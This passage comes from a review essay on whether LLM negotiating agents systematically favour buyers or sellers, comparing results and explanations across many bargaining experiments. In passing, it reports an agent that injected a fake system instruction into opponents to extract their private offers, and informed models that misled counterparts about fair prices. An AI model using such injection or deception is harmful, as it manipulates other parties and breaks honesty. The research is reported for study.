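On this reading, GPT-3.5 sold well below cost in English, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as sellers was about 27 units. Even on the printed figures, it was nearly 20. The largest difference between English and another language in the revised version was 1.1 units, which was not statistically significant. In the January version, English and Marwadi differed by 5.4 units, only a fifth of the 27-unit gap between the models.

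GPT-3.5's weak results as a seller also have a large effect on the English average. Each of the four models sold in about a quarter of the games, and their average gain as sellers was 7.12. Without GPT-3.5 as a seller, the average for the other three would be about 11.9, and the buyer share would fall from 64% to about 40%. If the calculation uses the printed figure for GPT-3.5 instead, the buyer share would fall to about 53%. Either way, one obsolete model accounts for most or all of the buyer's advantage in English.

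Removing the worst seller but keeping the best, GPT-4o, would be unfair. With both removed, the only sellers left are the two Claude models, and the buyer share is about 59% on the corrected figures. Buyers therefore still have some advantage, but this result depends on two small models from one company.

Language may still have affected individual models. When the language changed from English to Gujarati, GPT-4o's gain as a seller fell by about 5 units, while GPT-3.5's losses shrank by about 6. These changes largely cancel out in the average. A bazaar script that helped sellers should have improved both models' results, but only GPT-3.5's improved. This could happen if bargaining in Gujarati made all the models less consistent and so reduced the differences between them. Sinha and colleagues did not report significance tests for individual models, so the pattern is only suggestive.

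### Whether selling is harder than buying

An average over strong and weak models could favour buyers simply because weak models are worse at selling than at buying. Zhu and colleagues have the best evidence for this. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model altered the average discount from the list price by at most 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points.

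DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from a Chinese company, also served as a fixed opponent. When it played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the list price. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 17.4% off, which lowered the average payment by 14%. In the opposite pairing, GPT-3.5 as the buyer got 3.0% off and paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had when buying from itself. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the 14% as lost profit, but it is lost revenue. The goods cost the seller the same as before, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

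The design exaggerates the difference between the roles. A buyer who bargains badly will usually pay the list price at worst, which is only 6.5% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid, while a seller who bargains badly can end up at the wholesale price or below it. GPT-3.5 also did poorly as a buyer when measured against the available discount, half of which it lost. The average payment in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so a few houses probably affect the average far more than all the phones do.

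Other mistakes do not suggest that selling is harder. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 exceeded the buyer's budget in 6.3% of cases and sold below wholesale cost in 5.8%. For the smallest Qwen model in the main comparison, the figures were 11.8% and 7.9%. Stanford HAI describes an agent that was told to spend $500 on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. Liang and Xu's baseline models accepted losses more often as buyers (15%) than as sellers (4%), though the buyer has the harder calculation in their game.

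Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that capability helped both roles about equally. Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees in four parallel versions of the same market, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

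This is a fairer test of the two roles than one with fixed list prices. However, Anthropic did not measure each side's reservation price, so the results cannot show which role took more of the surplus. If capability helps both roles equally, it can produce large differences between pairs of models but no general advantage for buyers.

### The assistant behind the counter

Post-training for helpfulness could explain more directly why a model might sell too cheaply. Companies train assistants to satisfy the user they are talking to, and in NegotiationArena the other player takes the user's place. A model playing the seller may therefore treat the buyer as a customer to please. A model playing the buyer might also accommodate the seller, but granting a customer's request for a discount is closer to an assistant's usual work.

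In the best-known case, Project Vend, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to "generate profits" and warned that it could go bankrupt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that customers still talked it into discounts and free goods over the office's messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant had made Claude "far too willing" to go along with customers, in a passage quoted in a commentary on the first phase, also titled *Project Vend* (2025).

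The helpful-assistant account predicts this behaviour, and it happened with real customers and an explicit instruction to make money. But Claude also turned down an offer of $100 for a product worth $15. A seller eager to please would have accepted the offer, so that mistake looks more like poor commercial judgment. Anthropic attributed most of the failures to limited tools and support. Its employees were also unusual customers, since some were trying to trick Claude for fun.

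The shop's second phase shows that a model can become firmer without special training as a shopkeeper. After Anthropic added a second AI agent as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. *Project Vend 2*, an online summary of the second phase, notes that Claudius also received newer models, revised instructions and better tools. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear which of them caused the improvement.

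In Project Deal, instructions about bargaining style had little effect. Some employees told their agents to negotiate hard, and others asked them to be friendly. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect for sellers, and they had none for buyers either. A disposition from post-training could be strong enough to override such instructions, but the result would look the same if hard bargaining didn't get better prices among colleagues trading cheap household goods.

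Sellers that hold firm are harder for the helpful-assistant account to explain. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be a helpful assistant, but as a seller it kept almost all the surplus in Sinha and colleagues' English games. Its successors kept about 60% as sellers in Liang and Xu's self-play. Of the nine models that Zhu and colleagues compared, OpenAI's o3 was exceptionally good at resisting discounts as a seller and the best at winning them as a buyer. Sellers also come out ahead in TERMS-Bench.

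Liang and Xu reject the idea that post-training gives all models the same preference for buyers, because models from different companies don't broadly favour the same side. Their argument does not rule out an effect that differs between companies. One company might reward its models for agreeing with users while another rewards them for pursuing an assigned goal, and each could produce a different kind of seller. The buyer model that Liu and colleagues trained shows that post-training is powerful enough to do this, although they rewarded it directly for getting a good price.

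Liang and Xu leave the cause open because their nine models differ in both training text and post-training. They write that researchers would have to vary post-training while holding the underlying model's capability fixed to isolate its effect. Researchers could do this by post-training one pre-trained model in several ways and having each version play both buyer and seller, which would also hold the training text constant.

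## The explanation from prompts, information and rules

Another rival explanation is that most of the role asymmetry comes from the experimenter's decisions about what each model knows, who makes the first offer, when the game ends and how the prompts describe the two players. If so, changing these decisions should change which role does better, even when the models and the language stay the same.

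A feature of the set-up can explain an advantage for buyers only if it treats the two roles differently. In NegotiationArena, neither player knows the other's limit, so unequal knowledge cannot explain the buyers' advantage there, even if it affects prices elsewhere. The order of moves is a better candidate because the seller always moves first.

### The side that knew less took more

In the clearest test, Miceli-Barone and colleagues changed only what the players knew. Each of five models bargained against itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. The researchers drew each side's reservation price at random from a range, which for rice was $1.20 to $2.10 for the seller and $2.10 to $3.00 for the buyer. A game lasted up to six rounds, and both sides named their prices at the same time, so neither moved first.

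The game had four versions. In one, both players knew both limits. In two others, one player (the seller in one version, the buyer in the other) knew both limits, while the other player knew only its own limit and the range its opponent's fell in. In the last, both players knew only their own limit and the range their opponent's fell in. Each model played 80 games of each version, and at least 97.5% of them ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer share on completed deals, calculated from the published results.

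| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 71% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 67% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

With every model, the less informed side took more of the surplus. On the paper's scale, where zero is an even split, Claude Opus 4.7 had a seller advantage of −0.41 when only the seller knew both limits and +0.29 when only the buyer did. Averaged over the five models, the buyer's share was 65% in the first case and 35% in the second. This 30-point difference is about as large as the gap between Alibaba's and OpenAI's models in Liang and Xu's experiment, and it required no change of model or language.

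Standard theory predicts the opposite. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer will pay up to $2.60. The seller can ask for $2.55 and refuse to go lower, and the buyer should accept, because a gain of five cents is better than nothing. A buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can't safely do the same, since a bid that is too low may lose a profitable deal. The informed side can also hold out for several rounds to signal that it won't concede. The theoretical models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite therefore give most of the surplus to the informed side, although their rules differ somewhat from those of the experiment.

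### Why ignorance helped

The offers suggest an explanation, because models that did not know the other side's limit tended to open near the most favourable end of the range in their prompt. When buying rice, such a model would typically open at about $1.38, which a seller with a minimum of $1.80 cannot accept. If both sides knew each other's limits, a buyer who could pay $2.60 would typically open at about $1.90, just above the seller's minimum.

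About two thirds of uninformed buyers, and slightly more of the uninformed sellers, opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit. Only 5–7% of players did so when both sides knew both limits. The uninformed players then made larger concessions, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

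The informed models made poor use of what they knew and got no better a deal than the uninformed side. Their opening offers were slightly less demanding than when both sides had full information, and their final offers were less favourable to themselves by 13% of the surplus as sellers and 21% as buyers. They also tried to mislead, as when a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated the informed players' honesty at just over 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

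Ignorance may not be the only cause, because the uninformed players also received a range, and its favourable end could have served as an anchor. Varying the width of the range would help to separate the two effects, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not do this. They also used only self-play. An older small model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the reversal.

Words affected the results less than offers did. When GPT-5.2 could exchange only numbers, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by roughly half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. A culturally learned way of talking could therefore explain some of the buyer's gain, but the less informed side still had an advantage when neither side could talk.

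Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for the share of the surplus it captured. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with another, which put the average price above the buyer's limit. They then trained one model by having it play both roles against itself, with the same reward in each role and each side equally likely to be the informed one. Prices in most versions of the game moved in the seller's favour, and fewer games ended in a deal. This counts against the strongest form of the set-up explanation, since even-handed rules and rewards still produced an asymmetry between the roles.

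### The first price and the first move

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, three Gemini models bought a camera under three sets of rules. The table gives the average price each one paid.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
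| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid more when the seller opened at the higher price. On average, each extra dollar in the seller's opening price added about 36 cents to the final price. Moving first had a less consistent effect. When the buyer opened, the two Pro models paid about $10 and $21 less than when the seller opened at $520, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid about $10 more. The choice of buyer mattered more than either change, since the three buyers' average prices differed by up to $44 when the seller opened at $520.

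A $30 change in the opening price is modest, and the much larger effect that Takenami and colleagues found suggests that anchoring can produce a large asymmetry between buyers and sellers. But anchoring could explain the buyer's advantage in NegotiationArena only if the sellers opened too low. A seller who opens at 50 when the buyer would pay 60 has already given up half of the surplus.

### Stated power barely moved the price

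If models followed their prompts, a desperate seller would settle for less than a relaxed one. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Rationalis?* with a house listed at $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. When people bargained within these limits in an earlier experiment, the median price was $230,000, which split the $10,000 surplus evenly. When four small OpenAI models each bargained with themselves, their median prices were between $225,000 and $228,500, which gave the buyer 65–100% of the surplus.

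Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to make one side strong or weak. The strong seller had a house in high demand and no reason to hurry, while the weak seller faced a recession and wanted to sell "come what may". The strong buyer was an investor with several other options. The weak buyer had young children, an impatient wife and no other house in view. The researchers ran each scenario with and without a description of the house that included the prices of three nearby sales. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars, first with the description and then without it.

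| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 / 225.0 | 232.5 / 225.0 | 230.0 / 225.0 | 233.8 / 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 / 232.5 | 235.0 / 232.5 | 235.0 / 231.0 | 235.0 / 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 / 225.0 | 225.0 / 225.0 | 225.0 / 227.5 | 225.0 / 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 / 225.0 | 235.0 / 225.0 | 235.0 / 225.0 | 233.8 / 225.0 |

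The table allows sixteen comparisons between a strong and a weak version of the same role. The median price was identical in eleven, moved in the expected direction in two and moved in the wrong direction in three. With the description, o4-mini's desperate seller got $235,000 and its confident seller got $226,300.

This is a serious limit on the view that prompts control the split. In theory, though, better options raise a seller's reservation price or lower a buyer's, and here both reservation prices stayed the same whatever the story, so there was less reason for better options to change the split. Urgency should still have mattered. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in Liang and Xu's experiment, but those prompts stated the cost of delay as a number. The models may respond more readily to a stated cost than to a story about a growing family.

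Other parts of the prompts had effects that seem unintended. Removing the description of the house lowered GPT-4.1-mini's price to $225,000 in all six scenarios, including two in which both sides were equally strong or equally weak. The description alone did not raise the price, because GPT-4.1-mini also settled at $225,000 in the original games, which included it. The price rose only when the prompt combined the description with a story about power, and it rose even when the story favoured the buyer.

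The published buyer prompts also contain a target of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum, so a buyer could reach its target and take the whole surplus. The weak seller's preferred price was $240,000, which the buyer could not pay. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have settled at the only achievable target, so its prices alone don't show that it favours buyers.

### When other people write the instructions

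In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote one prompt for each role. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra instead asked each participant to write instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The agents bargained over a used Toyota Camry, which the seller could trade in for $18,000 and the buyer could get from a dealer for $22,000. Participants earned a bonus based on their average surplus in the two roles, so they all had the same goal. They could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them.

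Numerical representations of the prompts' text accounted for 63% of the variation in outcomes, and measured characteristics of the writers, such as personality and demographics, accounted for about 17%. If the wording had not mattered, only the model's randomness would have made the results vary. In *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) adds that the participants' identity accounted for 73% and that changing the model made little difference. When people bargained in person, the most common result was an even split. The agents' results were at least as widely spread as the people's, according to the abstract of the paper itself, *Agentic Interactions* (2026).

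These percentages measure differences between prompt writers, not whether buyers or sellers did better. A skilled writer gains in both roles, so skill at writing prompts need not favour either. The finding matters more for interpreting other experiments in which a researcher writes one buyer prompt and one seller prompt. Thousands of games with the same two prompts give a precise estimate for those prompts, but another researcher's wording might produce a different split.

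*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, shows which kinds of instruction help. For the study, 278 people from more than 40 countries competed by writing prompts for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, including the sale of a chair and two contracts with several issues to settle. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests).

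Agents with dominant prompts claimed more value in the sales. Agents with warm prompts also did better overall, apparently because they reached more deals. In the contract negotiations, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones when only completed deals counted, so leaving out failed negotiations would make warmth look like a weakness.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes three negotiating agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did well at both. "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to final, and some of them revealed their private information.

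Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth or dominance at random, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as the care their writers took. Their main analysis also has no term for the buyer's or seller's role. The analysis shows that instructions affect who gets the better deal, but instructions could favour buyers only if buyers received more effective ones than sellers.

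The competition results seem to conflict with Project Deal, where Anthropic found no clear benefit from aggressive instructions. The agents there could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent stayed in character while buying a bicycle. But Project Deal's real market had only 186 deals. The competition had nearly a thousand times as many negotiations, so it could detect much smaller effects.

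### Role names as a source of bias

Even a prompt that gives no advice on strategy usually contains the words "buyer" and "seller", which could act as headers in Schank's sense and activate a script. A model playing the buyer might ask for discounts and mention other shops because buyers often do so in its training text. A model playing the seller might be courteous and quote its cost plus a margin. The two sides could then behave differently even if they had the same information and stakes.

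Some prompts write the script out. In the rice scenario of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the buyer is a "budget-conscious shopper" who wants a good deal, and the seller is a market vendor hoping for "a modest profit". This buyer is very close to the Western consumer that Sinha and colleagues thought English text over-represents. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from an example and a set of instructions, so they also reflect what one model associates with shoppers and vendors. But they did not give buyers much of an advantage. Over all ten goods, the average buyer share was 54% when both sides knew both limits and 48% when neither did.

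Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, because buyers often did better than sellers in laboratory markets with symmetrical payoffs. In *The Framing of Negotiations*, Neale, Huber and Northcraft (1987) compared negotiators with ordinary role names to negotiators with neutral ones. If the payoffs are the same under both sets of names, and the gap appears only when the negotiators are called buyers and sellers, the names must contribute to it.

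None of the experiments on language models described so far includes this test, though it would be easy to run. In NegotiationArena, the seller could become "Player A", who holds X and wants at least 40 ZUP for it, and the buyer "Player B", who will give up at most 60. A model could still recognise a sale because one side pays in money, so another version could replace the ZUP with a second kind of object. Researchers could also reverse the names and call the player with the ZUP the seller, since someone who gives 50 ZUP for X is, in a sense, selling 50 ZUP. If the buyer share stayed at 65% in all these versions, the names could not be the cause. If it fell to 50% with neutral names and to 35% with reversed ones, the names would explain nearly all of the asymmetry.

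### A prompt can only call up what training put there

Defenders of the cultural argument can reasonably reply that the effects of prompts also depend on training. No programmer told models to open with an extreme offer when they don't know the other side's limit, so they must have learned to do it, perhaps from stories in which people haggle that way. And if the word "buyer" changes how a model bargains, the model's associations with that word also come from training.

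The reply is correct, but it applies to everything a model does, including arithmetic. The cultural argument is the narrower claim that English text favours buyers. Each model in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment had the same training in all four versions of the game, so its training text alone cannot explain why buyers did better in one version and sellers in another. Models may well have learned from text to make an aggressive first offer when they lack information, but that habit helps whichever side lacks the information, not buyers in particular.

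The reply is more persuasive about role names. If neutral names removed the buyer's advantage, the original wording could have caused that advantage by activating a script from the training data, so both explanations could be right. If buyers kept their advantage under neutral names, and nothing else in the prompt identified the exchange as a purchase, the cultural argument would be weaker because it would be hard to say what had activated a shopper's script.

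## Whether models bargaining in English favour buyers at all

The cultural argument is meant to explain why models bargaining in English favour buyers, so it depends on that advantage appearing consistently across English experiments. Researchers have reported conflicting results from the start. In February 2024, Bianchi and colleagues reported that most pairs of models settled at prices that favoured the buyer. The same month, Xia, He and colleagues reported in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* that buying was harder than selling.

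In later work, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) found prices close to the midpoint. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TERMS-Bench, found that 12 of 13 models did better as sellers. The table compares these results with those of the other experiments in English for which both sides' limits are known.

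| Study | Models | Game | Who opens | Result | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-4 and others | Object X, limits 40 and 60 | Seller | Most pairs below 50; 41 when GPT-4 buys | Buyer |
| Deng and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, self-play | Unnamed item, limits $1,000 to $1,900 | Seller | Average price within 9% of the surplus from the midpoint | Neither, or slightly the seller |
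| Jeon and colleagues | Six models, most with personalities | Object X, limits 40 and 60 | Seller | Buyers won 929 games, sellers 712; buyer share about 54% | Buyer, slightly |
| Shah and colleagues | Four small OpenAI models, self-play | House listed at $240,000, limits $225,000 and $235,000 | The list price comes first | Buyer share 65–100% | Buyer |
| Sinha and colleagues (revised version) | Four models, cross-play | Object X, limits 40 and 60 | Seller | Buyer share 64% | Buyer |
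| Liang and Xu | Nine models, self-play | Wholesale goods, $30 and $60 a unit | Each side in half the games | Buyer share 38–91%, average 53.5% | Depends on the model |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Five models, self-play | Ten cheap goods, limits private | Both at once | Buyer share 40–53%, average 48% | Neither |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thirteen models against a scripted opponent | Unnamed product, limits vary | Each side in half the games | Typical model's share 3.7 points higher as seller | Seller, slightly |

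More results in this table favour buyers than sellers, but three of those favouring buyers come from almost the same game, the one with object X. If something in that game helps buyers, all three experiments would show it. The house sale is weak evidence too, because its prompts gave buyers a target equal to the seller's minimum.

### Two weak sellers behind the buyers' 929 wins

Jeon and colleagues attribute the buyers' lead to factors such as initial offers, budget limits and strategy. Their results for individual models suggest a simpler cause, which is that two of the models were weak sellers. Gemini 1.5 Flash won only 16 of its 294 games as a seller, at an average price of 40.1, barely above its cost, and GPT-4 Turbo won 22 of 292. Buyers won 518 of these 586 games.

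In the other 1,151 games, sellers won 674 and buyers 411. The average price was about 53, a buyer share of 35%. These figures overstate the sellers' strength, because Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were still among the buyers and paid more than average. If the buyer's and seller's effects on price are additive, removing both models from both roles gives a price of about 51.7 and a buyer share of about 41%.

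This calculation drops the two worst sellers and keeps the two best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it doesn't show that the game favours sellers. The two models in the middle sold for 50.0 and 53.5 on average, an even split or slightly better for the seller. Even so, a buyer's advantage that depends on two of the six models is weak evidence for a script that all six should have learned from English text.

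The assigned personalities do not explain the buyers' lead. Sellers without one averaged 47.5 and buyers without one averaged 51.0. Combining these averages additively, as before, gives a buyer share of about 54%, the same as for all the games.

Prices depended far more on which model sold than on which model bought. Average prices ranged from 40.1 to 55.1 across sellers, but only from 46.1 to 52.0 across buyers. Bianchi and colleagues had found the reverse in nearly the same game, where all the models got similar prices as sellers and GPT-4 stood out as a buyer. Their explanation, that buyers have more flexible tactics, fits their own results but not the later ones.

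### Buying and selling against a scripted opponent

In self-play, a strong buyer and a weak seller look the same. TERMS-Bench avoids this ambiguity by having every model bargain against the same computer program, in one set of games as the buyer and in a matching set as the seller.

The program draws a private limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. If it neither accepts nor walks away, it makes a counteroffer, usually moving part of the way towards its limit. GPT-5.2 puts these decisions into words but cannot change them. Each model played 600 games as a buyer and 600 as a seller in which a deal was possible, and it made the first offer in half of them. In another 600 games, no price could satisfy both sides.

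The table gives each model's share of the surplus as a seller minus its share as a buyer, in percentage points. The last column counts failed deals as zero.

| Model | Developer's home | Gap on completed deals | Gap with failed deals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | China | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 9.2 | 8.5 |
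| Qwen 3.6 Plus | China | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | China | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | US | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | −6.3 | −6.5 |

Each of these gaps is twice the amount by which the average buyer share differs from 50%. On completed deals, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 74% of the surplus as a seller and 60% as a buyer, a gap of 14 points. The buyer's share was therefore 26% when Claude sold and 60% when it bought, an average of 43%, or 7 points below half. For the typical model, the average buyer share is 48%. The seller's advantage is small, but nine of the twelve positive gaps on completed deals are statistically significant.

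The gaps do not differ consistently between American and Chinese models. Claude Opus (American) and GLM (Chinese) have the largest gaps, while Grok (American) and Doubao (Chinese) have two of the smallest. The average gap is 5.5 points for the Chinese models and 4.8 for the American ones. A developer's location is a poor guide to its training text, since Chinese companies also train on a lot of English. Still, if a Western consumer's script pushed models towards buyers, one might expect the American models to favour sellers less. They do on average, but only because of GPT-4o-mini.

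The gap is more closely related to how aggressive the opening price was. The two Claude models and GLM opened highest when they made the first offer as sellers, at 78 or more on average. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 had a cost of 49.6 and faced a buyer who would pay up to 82.6. It opened at 88, came down to 83 and then 79, and ended with 89% of the surplus. Doubao conceded quickly in either role. When it opened as a seller, it settled in about two rounds on average, compared with five for GLM.

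Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations, which they say their results cannot separate. Models may have learned more firmly that sellers ask high than that buyers offer low. Alternatively, the permitted price range may give sellers more room to open boldly. If more of the range lies above the two parties' limits than below them, a seller can start further from a reasonable price than a buyer can. The scripted opponent would add to this effect, because its opening price depends partly on the distance between its limit and the edge of the range. Models would then face tougher openings when buying than when selling.

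All 13 models played the same set of games, so a lopsided price range would affect every one of them. Twelve results in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than twelve independent experiments would be. Zhang and colleagues also ran three simple programs that concede a fixed percentage each time and have no beliefs about how sellers behave. If these programs also did better as sellers, the cause would lie in the game, but the published comparison of the two roles covers only the language models.

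### The same model can lean either way

Comparing one model across experiments holds its training text constant. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 slightly favoured the buyer in the game with cheap goods, with a buyer share of 53% when neither side knew the other's limit. The equivalent figure in TERMS-Bench is 43%. GPT-5.5 was more consistent, at 44% and 45%.

GPT-4o-mini switched in the other direction, from 40% for the buyer in Liang and Xu's main experiment to about 53% in TERMS-Bench. The second figure covers an unusual selection of games, because GPT-4o-mini closed only 52% of the possible deals. As the seller in one possible deal, it opened at 90 to a buyer who could pay no more than 51.6, then ended the talks after a single counteroffer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports that the same model bought erratically, sometimes following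 one offer with a lower one.

Some of these changes may come from the different measures, since one study used self-play and another used a scripted opponent. But all the games were in English, and a general tendency of English text to favour buyers does not predict when a model will change which side it favours.

### Which differences could reverse the result

Opening rules do not explain why the buyer did better in all three experiments with object X. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports a systematic advantage for whichever side makes the first offer, and attributes most of the variation in final prices to early anchors. The seller made the first offer in all three experiments, so this advantage should have helped the seller.

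Deng and colleagues show when moving first is an advantage. They gave the buyer and seller mirror-image prompts, telling both to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". For each of 100 combinations of price limits, two copies of Gemini bargained ten times, mostly by exchanging bare offers. When neither knew the other's limit, the average deviation from the midpoint was about 8.7% of the surplus. A positive figure favours the seller on their scale, so the buyer may have received about 41% of the surplus, but Deng and colleagues describe the prices only as close to fair.

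When both copies knew both limits, the seller did much better. The buyer share was about 37% with patient players and 22% when the prompts told both sides to close the deal quickly. The standard theory of alternating offers explains why impatience helps whoever opens. Suppose that a deal one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same deal now, and that the player making an offer can expect a share *x*. The other player could refuse and make the next offer, which is worth δ*x* today, so the first player must concede that much and keeps the rest:

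*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1 / (1 + δ)

With δ near 1, the split is even. A δ of 0.59 gives the opener 63% and a δ of 0.28 gives 78%, which match the two sets of games. This match doesn't test the theory, because Deng and colleagues worked out δ from the prices. Better evidence for the theory is that the seller's percentage stayed roughly constant as the buyer's limit rose from $2,000 to $2,900.

What the players know can also change the result, in either direction. When Deng and colleagues withheld the buyer's limit from an impatient seller, while the buyer still knew both limits, the buyer share rose from 22% to 50%. A similar change had the opposite effect on the newer models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, where uninformed sellers also saw a range of possible limits.

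Changing the reservation prices (the buyer's and seller's limits) could reverse the result even if the models behaved the same way. If a seller always gets its cost plus 20%, a cost of 40 gives a price of 48. A buyer with a limit of 60 gets 60% of the surplus, but a buyer with a limit of 50 gets only 20%. The cost-plus pricing that Liang and Xu saw in some models would therefore favour buyers when the gap between the limits is wide and sellers when it is narrow. None of the studies with object X varied the limits of 40 and 60.

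In TERMS-Bench, counting failed deals as zero can change the size of a model's advantage, but it doesn't change whether any model does better as a buyer or a seller. GLM 5.1 closed every possible deal as a buyer but only 90% as a seller, apparently because it held out for more. On completed deals, it took about 78% of the surplus as a seller and 67% as a buyer. When failed deals count as zero, its share as a seller falls to about 70% and the gap shrinks by two thirds.

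The type of goods cannot explain the sharpest contrast. Object X has no name or use, and the product in the main version of TERMS-Bench is just as abstract, yet buyers did better with one and sellers with the other. Results with real products are also mixed. Buyers did well in the house sale, but sellers did better with three of the four models in Takenami and colleagues' test with Craigslist items.

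Model generation fits the pattern best. The buyers' lead in two of the experiments with object X depends heavily on old models that sold badly, and GPT-4o-mini, the only model to favour buyers in TERMS-Bench, is also the oldest and weakest model there. Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger seller's gap than 4.6, and GPT-5.5 had a larger one than 5.4. However, Gemini 1.0 Ultra is older than most of these models and did not favour buyers, while Qwen3-Max was a flagship and favoured them more than any other model in Liang and Xu's study. A weak seller predicts a buyer's advantage better than a model's age alone does.

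### What the data argument would have to add

Mixed results within English rule out the simplest version of the cultural-script explanation, in which English text gives models a general preference for buyers. Training text could still have an influence, but anyone defending that explanation has to predict in advance which English games will favour buyers and which will favour sellers.

Older models may have followed the shopper's script, and later training may have hidden it. Researchers could test this by running the same game on successive models from one company to see whether the buyer's advantage shrinks. But it would also shrink if newer models were better at selling, so a smaller advantage would not show that training had hidden the script.

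A defender of the script explanation could also reply that English text contains competing scripts. The suggestion that models have learned to expect high asking prices also appeals to training text, and it favours sellers. A model might ask for discounts like a shopper in one game and hold out like a dealer in another. To test this, researchers could give buyers and sellers mirrored limits and price ranges, then measure how far each opens from its own limit. If models still opened more boldly as sellers, the price range could not be the reason. The defender would also need to explain what determines which script a model follows, because otherwise the theory could fit either result afterwards without predicting which would occur.

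The most promising addition is that the script may depend on the product. English advice about used cars may mostly address buyers, while advice about handmade jewellery may mostly address sellers. Researchers could test this by changing only the product and keeping the limits, rules and role names fixed. Before running the games, they would need to count how often English text about each product favours buyers, because otherwise they could match almost any pattern of prices to a plausible script afterwards.

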